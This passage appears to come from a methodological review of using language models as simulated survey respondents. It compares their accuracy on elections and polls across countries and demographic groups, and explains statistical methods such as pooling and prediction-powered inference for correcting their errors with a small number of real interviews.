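Election results provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on a survey sample, but models may have memorised them if researchers simulate the election afterwards. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), which tested models on the 2017 German election, warns that the results were probably in the models' training data and calls for tests on later elections.

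*United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on elections that came after its training, the 2024 European Parliament elections in 27 countries. The model received descriptions of 26,047 eligible voters from a 2023 Eurobarometer, a survey that covers the whole European Union. Each prompt listed the competing parties and described the person's age, education, work, political interest, left–right position and views on the EU. The model had to predict whether the person would vote and for whom. The team obtained the predictions before the elections (LMU Munich, *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls*, 2024).

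The predictions were poor. The model predicted average turnout of 83 percent, but actual turnout was 49 percent. It correctly predicted the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and its average error in party vote shares ranged from 7 to 15 percentage points. The errors tended to be larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. In Germany, the model underestimated support for the far right.

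Predictions were more accurate in Western countries with widely used languages than in Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. All prompts in this comparison were in English, so prompt language can't explain the difference. When von der Heyde and colleagues tried prompts in other languages in a few countries, turnout predictions usually got worse. For party shares, English prompts did better in Germany and Sweden but slightly worse in France and Poland. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern, with even larger errors in turnout but smaller ones in vote shares.

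Part of the regional gap in the accuracy of turnout predictions could arise even if the model had learned about every country equally well. If a model predicts 83 percent turnout everywhere, it is off by 3 points where 80 percent vote and by 53 points where 30 percent do. Turnout in European elections tends to be lower in Eastern Europe, so the model would have larger errors there even if it made the same prediction for every country. The model did do better in countries with high turnout, and its predictions didn't account for whether voting was compulsory.

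This explanation doesn't apply to the party shares, which were also less accurate in the east. But party shares there may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as voters switching parties more often. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the model's error in each country with the error of a simple forecast, such as the previous election's result. The voter descriptions were also a year old and didn't name a preferred party, unlike the American backstories that Argyle and colleagues used. When the prompts left out political attitudes, the predictions became even less accurate.

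GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. The election is still a harder test of evenness across countries than the new 2026 polls, because it covered poorer EU members and many more languages, though it included no country outside Europe.

### The 2026 US Senate elections

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tests a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on 14 competitive US Senate races. The company drew 1,000 personas for each state from detailed population data adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent figures on party support. It finalized its forecasts five weeks before the vote and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

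| Measure | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did better than the simulation, mostly because they leaned less towards the Republicans. Removing the average error from each (by subtracting its square from the squared root-mean-square error, then taking the square root) leaves errors of about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls.

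The fourteen races were also held on the same day, so they are not independent tests. If a late national swing towards the Democrats makes one forecast too Republican, it probably does the same to the others. So most of the difference could come from something particular to this election.

Verasight has a commercial interest in showing that real polls do better. Setting the forecasts in advance made it harder for the company to choose a favourable result afterwards, but it still chose the model and the method. In an earlier Verasight test, Morris and colleagues came within 1.8 points of a real poll on which party Americans would support for Congress. The Senate test was harder because it covered individual states and compared predictions with a later election instead of a current poll.

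The polling averages are also a fairly weak standard, because they were five weeks old by election day. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. The pollsters' average errors in the margin ranged from 2.1 to 7.2 points, and every poll that missed by more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats. A good late poll could therefore be much more accurate than either forecast in Verasight's test, but real polls could also have large errors in the same direction as the simulation's.

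A simulation of the 2026 House elections leaned the other way, estimating a Democratic lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated voters biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. Personas with only demographic information produced a less Democratic result. The direction of a simulation's error can therefore depend on how researchers build it, and a correction that works for one American simulation may make another worse.

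Even these tests provide little evidence about elections elsewhere. According to *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), all previous census-based election simulations were developed for the United States. Many countries in Africa and Asia have no polling average like the one Verasight used, so a comparison there would need another standard, such as the previous election's result.

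## Uneven accuracy between groups within one country

Many users of simulated samples want results for part of a population, such as Catholics, older voters or people without a degree. An accurate national figure is little evidence that these results are accurate too, because

national error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …,

where w is a group's share of the population and e is the simulation's error for that group, which can be positive or negative. Errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did for Democrats and Republicans in the simulation by Morris and colleagues. Errors for small groups hardly count. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population and the simulation misses its opinion by 30 points, the national figure moves by only 1.5 points.

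### The right total from the wrong people

The experiment in *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) shows how a national estimate can improve while the estimates for groups within the country stay wrong. The researchers simulated real respondents to two American surveys, a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and the 2023 ISSP survey on national identity. Some prompts gave the respondent's own profile of 15 demographic facts, and others gave the profile of a different respondent chosen at random.

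In one version of the test, the models received no information about the person except the profile. The right and the wrong profiles each brought the national answer shares 8 to 10 percentage points closer to the real ones than a prompt with no profile. But only the right profiles helped the models reproduce differences between groups. For differences of at least 5 points that were unlikely to be due to chance, Wang and colleagues checked whether the simulation also showed a clear difference in the same direction. In the Pew survey, the models reproduced 40 percent of these differences with the right profiles and about 1 percent with the wrong ones. A researcher who compared only national results would have thought the two simulations were about equally good.

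Neither was accurate in absolute terms. Even when the prompts included eight of each respondent's answers to other questions, but no profile, the 11 open models' national distributions were off by 22 to 51 points, compared with about 2 points for a regression fitted to other respondents' answers to the same questions.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated respondents could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Pew gave a language model the demographic profiles and earlier answers of members of its survey panel, then had it complete new questionnaires as each person, with one answer per question. Researchers often call these simulated people digital twins.

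Pew's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. It also reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

A shortage of text is unlikely to explain the result for Republicans, because Americans write about Republicans constantly. The result is consistent with many earlier studies in which, according to a Pew Research Center Q&A, AI represented Republican viewpoints less well than Democratic ones. But the simulation by Morris and colleagues, which also drew on real people's past interviews, was less accurate for Democrats than for Republicans.

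### Are groups too different or too similar?

Pew found that twins exaggerate differences between groups. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that simulated differences were typically only about a fifth as large as the real ones. Morris and colleagues also found that the simulated differences between the two parties were too small.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up disagreement within groups and differences between groups. A simulation can understate disagreement within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy, but the simulation puts support at 90 and 10 percent. The simulated members of each group agree with each other much more than real members do, yet the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 80.

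The national results would not reveal the problem. Support is 50 percent in both cases, and so is the overall spread, since

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages.

The variance within groups plus the variance between them is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25 for the real population and 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 for the simulated one. The total is the same, but in the simulation people disagree less with members of their own group and the groups are further apart.

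A model can also exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others if it always gives each person the most common answer in their group.

| | Real support, group A | Real support, group B | Real difference | Simulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with opposite majorities | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 points |
| Groups with the same majority | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0 points |

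The simulated groups become completely opposed when the groups' majorities disagree, and identical when the majorities agree. Whether a study finds that models exaggerate or flatten group differences may therefore depend on its questions. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models compressed differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others.

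The results also depend on how researchers read the models' answers. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each option, while Pew took one answer per twin. Wang and colleagues warn that taking single answers can make a group look nearly unanimous, because instruction-tuned models tend to repeat their most probable answer.

They also looked only at differences that exist among real people, so their results leave out any false ones that the models produced. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one demographic fact at a time in the personas. The models' answers changed with every fact, even where the human data showed no such effect. A simulation could therefore shrink most real differences and still add false ones.

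Pew and Morris et al. both simulated Americans from real people's records, and it is still unclear why one simulation exaggerated the differences between groups while the other understated the differences between the parties. Running both methods on the same questions, with the same model, would show whether the topics or the way the twins were built caused the discrepancy.

### Which differences disappear

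Wang and colleagues gave models each respondent's profile and eight earlier answers, but they still missed 55 percent of the real group differences in the Pew survey. The models did much better on questions about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality.

| Type of difference | Reproduced by the typical language model | Reproduced by a regression |
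|---|---|---|
| Circumstances (474 differences) | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes (807 differences) | 22% | 77% |

The regression was trained on real answers to the same questions, which someone simulating a new question would not have. Still, its results show that the profiles and earlier answers contained enough information to recover most of the differences.

Some of the errors would change a study's conclusions. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to think that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority. Seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the regression put them 17 points apart. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

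The models were least accurate at simulating differences by religion and ethnic origin. The typical simulated difference in attitudes between religious groups was zero. In the survey on national identity, differences by ethnic origin also nearly disappeared, and almost half of the clear differences the models did produce were in the wrong direction. For example, real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. Six models reversed this difference, perhaps because of associations in their training text.

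Larger models reproduced more of the differences. In the Pew survey, they reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more than smaller models from the same family. The best models, including commercial ones, reproduced about 60 percent, compared with 82 percent for the regression. A lower average error did not guarantee better conclusions. Adding the profile reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average error in group differences by 1.9 points, but the model got the direction of 104 more differences wrong.

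Ratto's results cast doubt on whether circumstances are always easier to simulate. On some questions, the three models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience. The two studies may be compatible, because a person's profile predicts some circumstances better than others. For example, share ownership depends heavily on income, which the prompt states, while trouble getting medical care may depend much more on where people live and how others treat them.

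Ratto also found that using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. A model can do worse than the average and still have learned something about how the groups differ. Suppose two equally large groups stand at 45 and 55 percent. The average misses each by 5 points. A model that predicts 57 and 67 percent gets the difference right but misses each group by 12 points. The average also comes from the real survey, so it isn't available for a question that nobody has asked. Where a national result exists, a researcher can use it to correct the group estimates.

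### Answers that follow the label

Wang and colleagues used the mismatched profiles to find out where the simulated group differences came from. In the real survey, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the simulation, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped respondents by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped the same answers by the respondents' real incomes, even though each prompt also contained eight of the real person's answers.

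The models were therefore answering mostly from the demographic label, which works reasonably well for share ownership. So if the twins reproduce a well-known difference between rich and poor, or between the parties, that is weak evidence that individual twins resemble their human counterparts.

Language models are also less accurate for people whose traits predict conflicting opinions. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models, from tiny ones to commercial cloud services, on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. The models relied heavily on the respondent's party for every issue. There was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately, and they performed substantially worse for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans.

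Suppose 80 percent of white Republicans and 50 percent of Black Republicans oppose a policy. A model that uses only party might predict 80 percent for both groups. That would be correct for white Republicans but 30 points too high for Black Republicans. If Black respondents were 3 percent of the Republicans in the sample, the estimate for Republicans as a whole would be only 0.9 points too high.

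Some of the measured error for rare groups comes from sampling noise in the human survey. But the result goes against the common hope that simulation will be most useful for people pollsters struggle to reach. Researchers also have the fewest real answers from these people to check the simulation against.

Shor and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts about respondents in a prompt, while keeping the wording the same, could shift models' estimates of national opinion by 10 points or more. A comparison of groups based on one prompt may therefore partly reflect the order in which the researcher listed their traits. Testing several orders would show how large this effect is, but averaging the results wouldn't remove an error that all the orders share.

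### Do detailed personas help?

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether listing more traits helps models simulate groups accurately. They used 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and described each real respondent by up to eight traits: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They then compared the simulated answers with those from the same prompts without a persona, across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

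The personas produced no clear overall improvement and in many cases made the match significantly worse. The match hardly changed on most questions and worsened mainly on a few questions and for groups with few members in the survey.

Personas can make a model much less accurate for a small group without changing its average error. Suppose a model without personas is off by 10 points for each of two groups, which make up 90 and 10 percent of the population. With personas, it is off by 8 points for the large group and 28 for the small one. The average error per person is 10 points in both cases (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 28 = 10 with personas).

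Taday Morocho and colleagues tested only two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, which are small and far behind today's leading models. Personas may still be useful for studying groups despite these results. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding the respondent's own profile reduced the error in group differences for seven of 11 models in the Pew survey and eight of 11 in the ISSP. Without some description of the person, a model has little basis for telling groups apart. Dropping religion and four other facts from the profile cut the share of religious differences reproduced by the typical model from 23 to 13 percent.

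### Chile

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reports one of the larger tests elsewhere. Its human data came from 1,482 face-to-face interviews that the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean research institute, conducted in August and September 2024. The study simulated each respondent on 16 questions with four models and two kinds of prompt, for a total of 189,696 simulated profiles. One prompt gave only demographic facts, and the other added political interest and ideology.

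The simulations did best on trust in institutions, where some scores exceeded 0.90. The scores were accuracy, which is the share of exact matches, and F1, which combines two rates for a given answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For a given answer, precision is the share of simulated people giving it whose real counterparts also gave it. Recall is the share of real people giving it whose simulated counterparts also gave it.

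Scores above 0.90 seem too high for an ordinary four-option question. People with the same background disagree, and no model can match 90 percent of them unless nearly all give the same answer. The high scores therefore probably reflect very one-sided opinions about some institutions, or how the researchers grouped the options, more than detailed knowledge of Chileans.

González-Bustamante and colleagues compared how accurately GPT-4o mini simulated men and women, urban and rural residents, and four age groups. The match was best for people aged 45 to 59, but this may only be because they agree with one another more, which makes any group easier to match.

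### Singapore

Singapore has a Chinese majority, large Malay and Indian minorities, and no majority religion. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* describes a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues that compared the accuracy of simulated Singaporeans across demographic groups. Accuracy was higher for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much lower for Malays aged 35 to 44.

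Belonging to the majority can't fully explain this pattern, because Christians are a minority in Singapore. The models may have learned more about Christian opinions from English text, much of which comes from countries with a Christian tradition. Singaporean Christians also differ from other Singaporeans in education and income, so religion itself may not be the reason.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* tests the newer GPT-5.4, which simulated each of the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey 30 times. The questions covered immigration and which behaviours are justifiable. The simulated national averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little. When the researchers mapped which answers tended to come from the same people, the simulated map looked little like the human one.

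### Are the same groups disadvantaged everywhere?

Accuracy does not vary consistently with age across these studies. It was higher for young people in Singapore but highest for people aged 45 to 59 in Chile. Even within the United States, Pew disagrees with Morris and colleagues about which party's supporters models simulate worse.

The most consistent finding is lower accuracy for racial and ethnic minorities. Ratto found it in the American and Canadian surveys, Pew found it for Black Americans, and Tan and colleagues found it for some Malays. Ratto's models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. But these results come from three countries, all rich and with a great deal of English text, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. The Chilean comparison didn't cover ethnicity, education or income, so it can't show whether models are less accurate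 for the same groups there.

A researcher who finds that a model simulates poorer Americans accurately therefore has little reason to assume that it does the same for poorer Chileans. Jian and colleagues simulated 2,420 groups in 59 countries, and their results would allow a better comparison because they used the same models and questions everywhere. Measuring each group's accuracy relative to its country's average would show whether, for example, the models simulate older women badly in most countries or only in some.

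## Finding and correcting uneven accuracy with few interviews

If a simulation's accuracy for Americans is a poor guide to its accuracy for Chileans, a researcher has to check each population against real answers. They can use an existing survey or a few new interviews to find where the simulation is inaccurate, and then use the same answers to correct some of its errors.

### A procedure for finding weak spots

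Before generating any answers, the researcher should write down the simulation's purpose, the model, prompt and answer format it will use, and how to judge its accuracy. Otherwise it is easy to try many versions and keep one that was accurate by luck. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales with 252 combinations of model, temperature (which controls randomness), personal detail and question layout. The real correlation between the scales was 0.26, while the simulated ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the most accurate version's estimate from 0.24 to −0.18.

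The same study used 66 combinations of settings to rerun one of the tests by Argyle and colleagues, which measured how Americans' traits and opinions are related. Agreement with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original simulation. The settings that did best on this test had done worse than most on the two scales, so a researcher can't simply copy settings that worked elsewhere.

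A researcher can choose among several prompts using half of the human data and test the winner on the other half, but this requires enough people. With the 85 respondents, the winning version missed the correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. With 500 respondents in the American test, agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

Next, the researcher should simulate the same questions in every country and score each country and group separately. The scores should include the sign of each error, because errors in opposite directions distort comparisons between countries.

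The human survey's sampling error then has to come off each score, or small samples will look badly simulated. With squared errors, the correction is

corrected error = observed error − V/n,

where V measures how divided people's answers are and n is the number of people interviewed. Surveys that interview many people in the same villages or neighbourhoods are less precise than their size suggests. If clustering doubles the sampling variance of a survey of 1,000 people, n should be 500.

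Running the simulation at least twice shows how much the scores change by chance. For four leading models, Bang and colleagues found that the errors in two identical runs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, so most of the error was stable. But if Ghana's error is 1 point larger than Germany's in one run and 1 point smaller in the next, the simulation provides no evidence of a gap. More runs reduce this noise, but they don't remove errors that recur in every run.

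The researcher should also score predictions that need no language model, such as equal shares for every option, the average of neighbouring countries or the previous survey's result. If these show the same accuracy gap between countries, the gap may come from the questions or from how typical each country's opinions are. Old results can be much more accurate than a simulation. In weekly American polls, the previous result for the same question, typically 12 days old, was as accurate as a survey of 286 respondents. Combining it with any model's prediction raised that number to 288 at most.

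Some test questions should come from surveys conducted after the model's training cutoff. Otherwise, the model may seem better at simulating countries whose results are widely published.

Finally, the report should give the errors for the worst countries and groups alongside the average. Averages also hide differences between questions. On a quarter of the older questions in the study by Bang and colleagues, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, had an error at least as large as the typical error of a 22-person poll. On another quarter, its error was no larger than that of a 179-person poll.

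The country that ranks worst in any comparison does so partly by chance, so its measured error tends to overstate its true error. To reduce this problem, a researcher can use half of the questions to find the worst countries and the other half to measure their errors.

This check needs few interviews if the model's accuracy differs greatly between countries. Suppose a researcher asks 100 randomly chosen people in each of two countries 20 questions, with V averaging 0.5. If the model is as accurate as a sample of 79 respondents in one country and 17 in the other, the observed squared errors will average about 0.011 and 0.034. A threefold difference should usually be visible, though one or two very inaccurate predictions could mislead the researcher. Detecting a much smaller difference would require more questions or more people.

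### Pooling interviews with a simulation

The simplest way to combine interviews with a simulation is to treat the model's prediction as some number of extra respondents:

pooled estimate = (n × interview result + w × prediction) / (n + w),

where n is the number of interviews and w is the weight. Suppose 40 of 100 people support a policy and the model predicts 57 percent. With a weight of 17, the pooled estimate is 42.5 percent. With a weight of 79, it is 47.5 percent.

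The best weight is the model's worth in respondents, r. Bang and colleagues prove that the pooled estimate is then as accurate, on average, as n + r interviews. In general, its squared error divided by that of the interviews alone is

n(n + w²/r) / (n + w)².

Any weight up to twice the true worth improves on the interviews alone. Larger weights can make the estimate worse. This can happen when a researcher estimates the weight in a country that the model simulates well and uses it in one that the model simulates less well. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on a set of American questions and 17 on Afrobarometer. The table shows how many interviews the pooled estimate would equal if the true worth is 17.

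| Weight given to the model | With 20 interviews | With 100 interviews | With 1,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interviews only) | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 17 (the true worth) | 37 | 117 | 1,017 |
| 23 (average over all the older surveys) | 36 | 115 | 1,015 |
| 34 (twice the true worth) | 33 | 107 | 1,001 |
| 79 (the American worth) | 25 | 69 | 852 |

With 100 interviews, the right weight cuts the squared error by about 15 percent, while the American weight raises it by about 46 percent. Using the American weight is equivalent to losing 31 interviews, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model. With fewer than about 30 interviews, even the American weight helps, because a poll that small is very inaccurate by itself.

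Estimating the weight from a broad mix of surveys is much safer. Bang and colleagues tested this for 16 models on seven older survey programmes and a set of new polls. They estimated a model's worth on each older programme from the other six, and its worth on the new polls from all the older surveys. The estimates ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times the true worth. Pooling beat the interviews alone in all 128 combinations of model and survey, whether there were 5, 20 or 100 interviews. With 100 interviews, it typically achieved 86 percent of the improvement possible with the right weight.

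Badly simulated surveys strongly affect such an average, which helps keep the weight low. But a weight that is safe for Afrobarometer as a whole may be too high for its least documented countries. If the model has memorised some of the older results, the weight will also be too high for new questions. When in doubt, a low weight is the safer choice, because using too low a weight only loses some of the possible improvement.

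### Putting real results in the prompt

A national result can also help a model estimate the opinions of groups within the country. Bang and colleagues tested this with 246 questions from weekly American polls and 20 groups defined by traits such as age, race and party. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for a group were as accurate as interviewing 27 of its members when the prompt contained no real results, and 163 when it included the national result for the same question. Using the national result itself as the estimate for every group was as accurate as interviewing 15 members.

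Much of the improvement comes from arithmetic that a researcher could do without changing the prompt:

group estimate = real national result + (simulated group result − simulated national result).

Suppose a model predicts 62 percent support among young people and 50 percent nationally, but the real national figure is 40 percent. Adding the model's 12-point gap to the real figure gives a corrected estimate of 52 percent for young people. If the model was 10 points too high for everyone, the correction removes the whole error. In the American polls, this correction alone raised the model's worth from 27 to 116.

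The method works only if the model makes similar errors for the group and for the nation. When the two errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, the calculation multiplies the estimate's worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.8 multiplies it by 2.5, but a correlation below 0.5 reduces it. The correlations in the American polls ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

Nobody has tested the method for groups in countries with little online text. A national result would help much less if, for example, a model's estimates were 10 points too high for city dwellers in Chad and 15 points too low for herders. Even in the United States, the benefit was smaller for some groups. With the national result in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were worth 103 respondents for Black Americans and 118 for Hispanic Americans. When the three smallest models tested on party groups were given the national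 result, their predictions were less accurate than using that result as the estimate for every party.

The national result also has to be accurate. The American polls interviewed between 1,381 and 3,166 registered voters. If the national result came from only 100 interviews, its sampling error would carry over to every group, and an estimate worth 163 interviews would then be worth a little over 60. That is still more than the model's estimate is worth without any real result.

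Results from other questions in the same survey also help, but less. With real answers to three other questions, Claude Fable 5.2's simulation of the whole population was worth 38 respondents instead of 31, and with half of the survey it was worth about 50. Recent results from other American pollsters hardly helped, so some of the benefit may come from learning one pollster's habits rather than the public's opinions. In an experiment described earlier, Jian and colleagues also found that real answers to three other questions improved simulations most in poorer countries. This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work there.

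A researcher who can conduct only a few interviews usually gets better results by spreading them over the whole questionnaire. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and pooling the results with Claude Fable 5.2 was equivalent to 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half of the questions and simulating the rest.

### Prediction-powered inference

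Pooling leaves part of the model's bias in the estimate. Prediction-powered inference uses interviews to remove it. The method needs a small random sample of real people and a large file, such as census records, that describes people in the same population but doesn't contain their answers. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. Then

estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) among the interviewees.

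Suppose a model predicts 60 percent support for a policy across a country's census records. It predicts 58 percent for the 100 people interviewed, but only 45 percent of them support the policy. The model is 13 points too high for these people, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 13 = 47 percent. This is 2 points above the interview result because, according to the model, the sample included slightly too many people likely to oppose the policy.

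The estimate is right on average however biased the model is, and with enough interviews, its 95 percent confidence interval contains the true figure about 95 percent of the time. Wei and Zhu (2026) set out the conditions for this in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. The interviews and the large file must represent the same population, so an old census could cause problems in a country that has changed quickly. They must also record people's traits in the same way, and the model must not have learned from the answers used to correct it. The method doesn't fix a survey that misses certain kinds of people, and it becomes unreliable with very small samples.

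Removing bias is not the main benefit, because a random sample of interviews is already unbiased. The benefit is greater precision, which depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. If its predictions are on the right scale and explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, n interviews become as precise as

n / (1 − R²)

interviews. An R² of 0.10 makes 100 interviews as good as 111.

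A model can predict a country's average well and still add almost no precision to a small set of interviews. In Wang's simulation of European respondents, which used small, old models, the correlation between simulated and real answers within countries was at most 0.028. Its square is less than 0.001, so adding the simulated answers would make 100 interviews only as precise as about 100.1. Even the regression in that study, with a correlation of 0.21, would make them only as precise as about 105.

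Wei and Zhu measured the benefit on 83 opinion and health questions from two American surveys, using census data on more than three million people. Statistical models trained on real survey answers made the surveys as precise as surveys of 7 to 12 percent more people. The best language models gave a gain equivalent to adding less than 3 percent more people. Language models may still be useful where there are no earlier answers to train on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted individuals' answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people.

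### How much of the correction comes from the model?

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with only 100 human answers on three American survey questions, about calories eaten per day, living standards compared with one's parents', and the Supreme Court. Four ways of simulating the answers missed the true average by 35 to 86 percent of its value before correction, and typically by 3 to 5 percent afterward.

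Most of the improvement comes from the 100 real answers, which give a fairly accurate average even without a model. Krsteski and colleagues multiplied each prediction by a weight, λ, where 1 uses the predictions fully and 0 ignores them, and chose the λ that made the estimate most precise. The best values averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the interviews alone. With the best λ, adding the model improved precision as much as adding 1 to 14 interviews to the 100.

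A national correction can also make some groups' estimates worse. On the diet question, shifting all the predictions to fit the corrected national average reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. The same shift can't correct the estimates for both men and women if the model's errors for them differ. For the same reason, one correction for a whole continent could improve its average while making some countries' estimates worse.

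### Can a correction carry over to a new country?

The correction that Krsteski and colleagues tested applies to one question in one population, so a new question or country needs new interviews. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) proposes a way to use errors from past surveys when a new survey has no interviews.

Suppose a researcher simulates a survey question in 19 countries where the real results are known, and the real figures fall between 12 points below and 8 points above the simulated ones. If a 20th country is no different in kind from these, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it has a 10 percent chance of being the lowest or the highest. The range from 12 points below to 8 points above the new country's simulated figure therefore has a 90 percent chance of containing the real survey result. This holds even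 if the model is badly biased, but the range will be wide if past errors varied a lot.

Tan and Zrnic tested the method on Americans' ratings of social and political groups from 0 to 100. They used GPT-3.5's errors in 2016 to set the ranges for 33 average ratings in 2020. The ranges contained the real average 97 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for ordinary confidence intervals that treated simulated people as real. But the typical range was 30 points wide. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about six interviews would give an equally precise estimate.

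The method depends on what Tan and Zrnic call task exchangeability, which means that the new case could just as well have been any of the past ones. This is plausible for the same American questions four years later, but much less so for a country that has never had a survey, because whatever prevented surveys there, such as poverty or conflict, may also make the country harder to simulate. The true error could then be larger than any past error. Tan and Zrnic prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the new case becomes less like the old ones, and that giving more weight to similar cases can help. But measuring how much the new country's error differs requires real answers from that country.

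Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over many cases. If the ranges always contain the real results for 80 easily simulated countries out of 100, they could fail in half of the other 20 and still be right 90 percent of the time. Setting the ranges from errors in similar countries reduces this problem. For Chad, a researcher could use the errors from the other 37 countries in Afrobarometer's tenth round, which are a better guide than errors from Europe or the United States.

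### What researchers have to disclose

AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires researchers to label AI-generated cases and describe how they generated the answers. AAPOR's *Call for Comments* on its revised code also emphasises reporting the number of human responses and using measures of precision appropriately. Both matter for a mixed sample, because a result based on 100 interviews and 10,000 simulated people could otherwise look like a very large poll.

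Market researchers have similar rules. ESOMAR, an international industry association, updated its code with the International Chamber of Commerce in 2025. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, researchers who publish results must tell the public if they used AI or synthetic data. They must also disclose gaps in the research and the extent of human oversight. The code is mandatory for ESOMAR members, and more than 60 associations have endorsed it, as Daily Research News reported. In the United States, Insights Association's *Code in Action* advises against presenting synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation.

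A researcher who simulates several countries should describe the method and also publish the error for each country, the number of real people used to calculate it, and which countries had no human data. Readers can't determine how accurate the simulation is for each population from a description of the method alone.

### Corrections need data where data are scarce

All of these corrections are most reliable with real answers from the population being simulated. Prediction-powered inference requires interviews with that population, and so does getting a national survey result to include in the prompt. A researcher can borrow a pooling weight or a range of errors from other countries, but needs local answers to check whether they fit.

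Simulation also adds the least precision where surveys are scarce. A random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of up to 9.8 percentage points. Pooling it with a model equivalent to 79 respondents, as in the American example, reduces the margin to 7.3 points. A model equivalent to 17 respondents, as in the African example, reduces it only to 9.1 points. Bang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep full human samples for populations that are underrepresented online.
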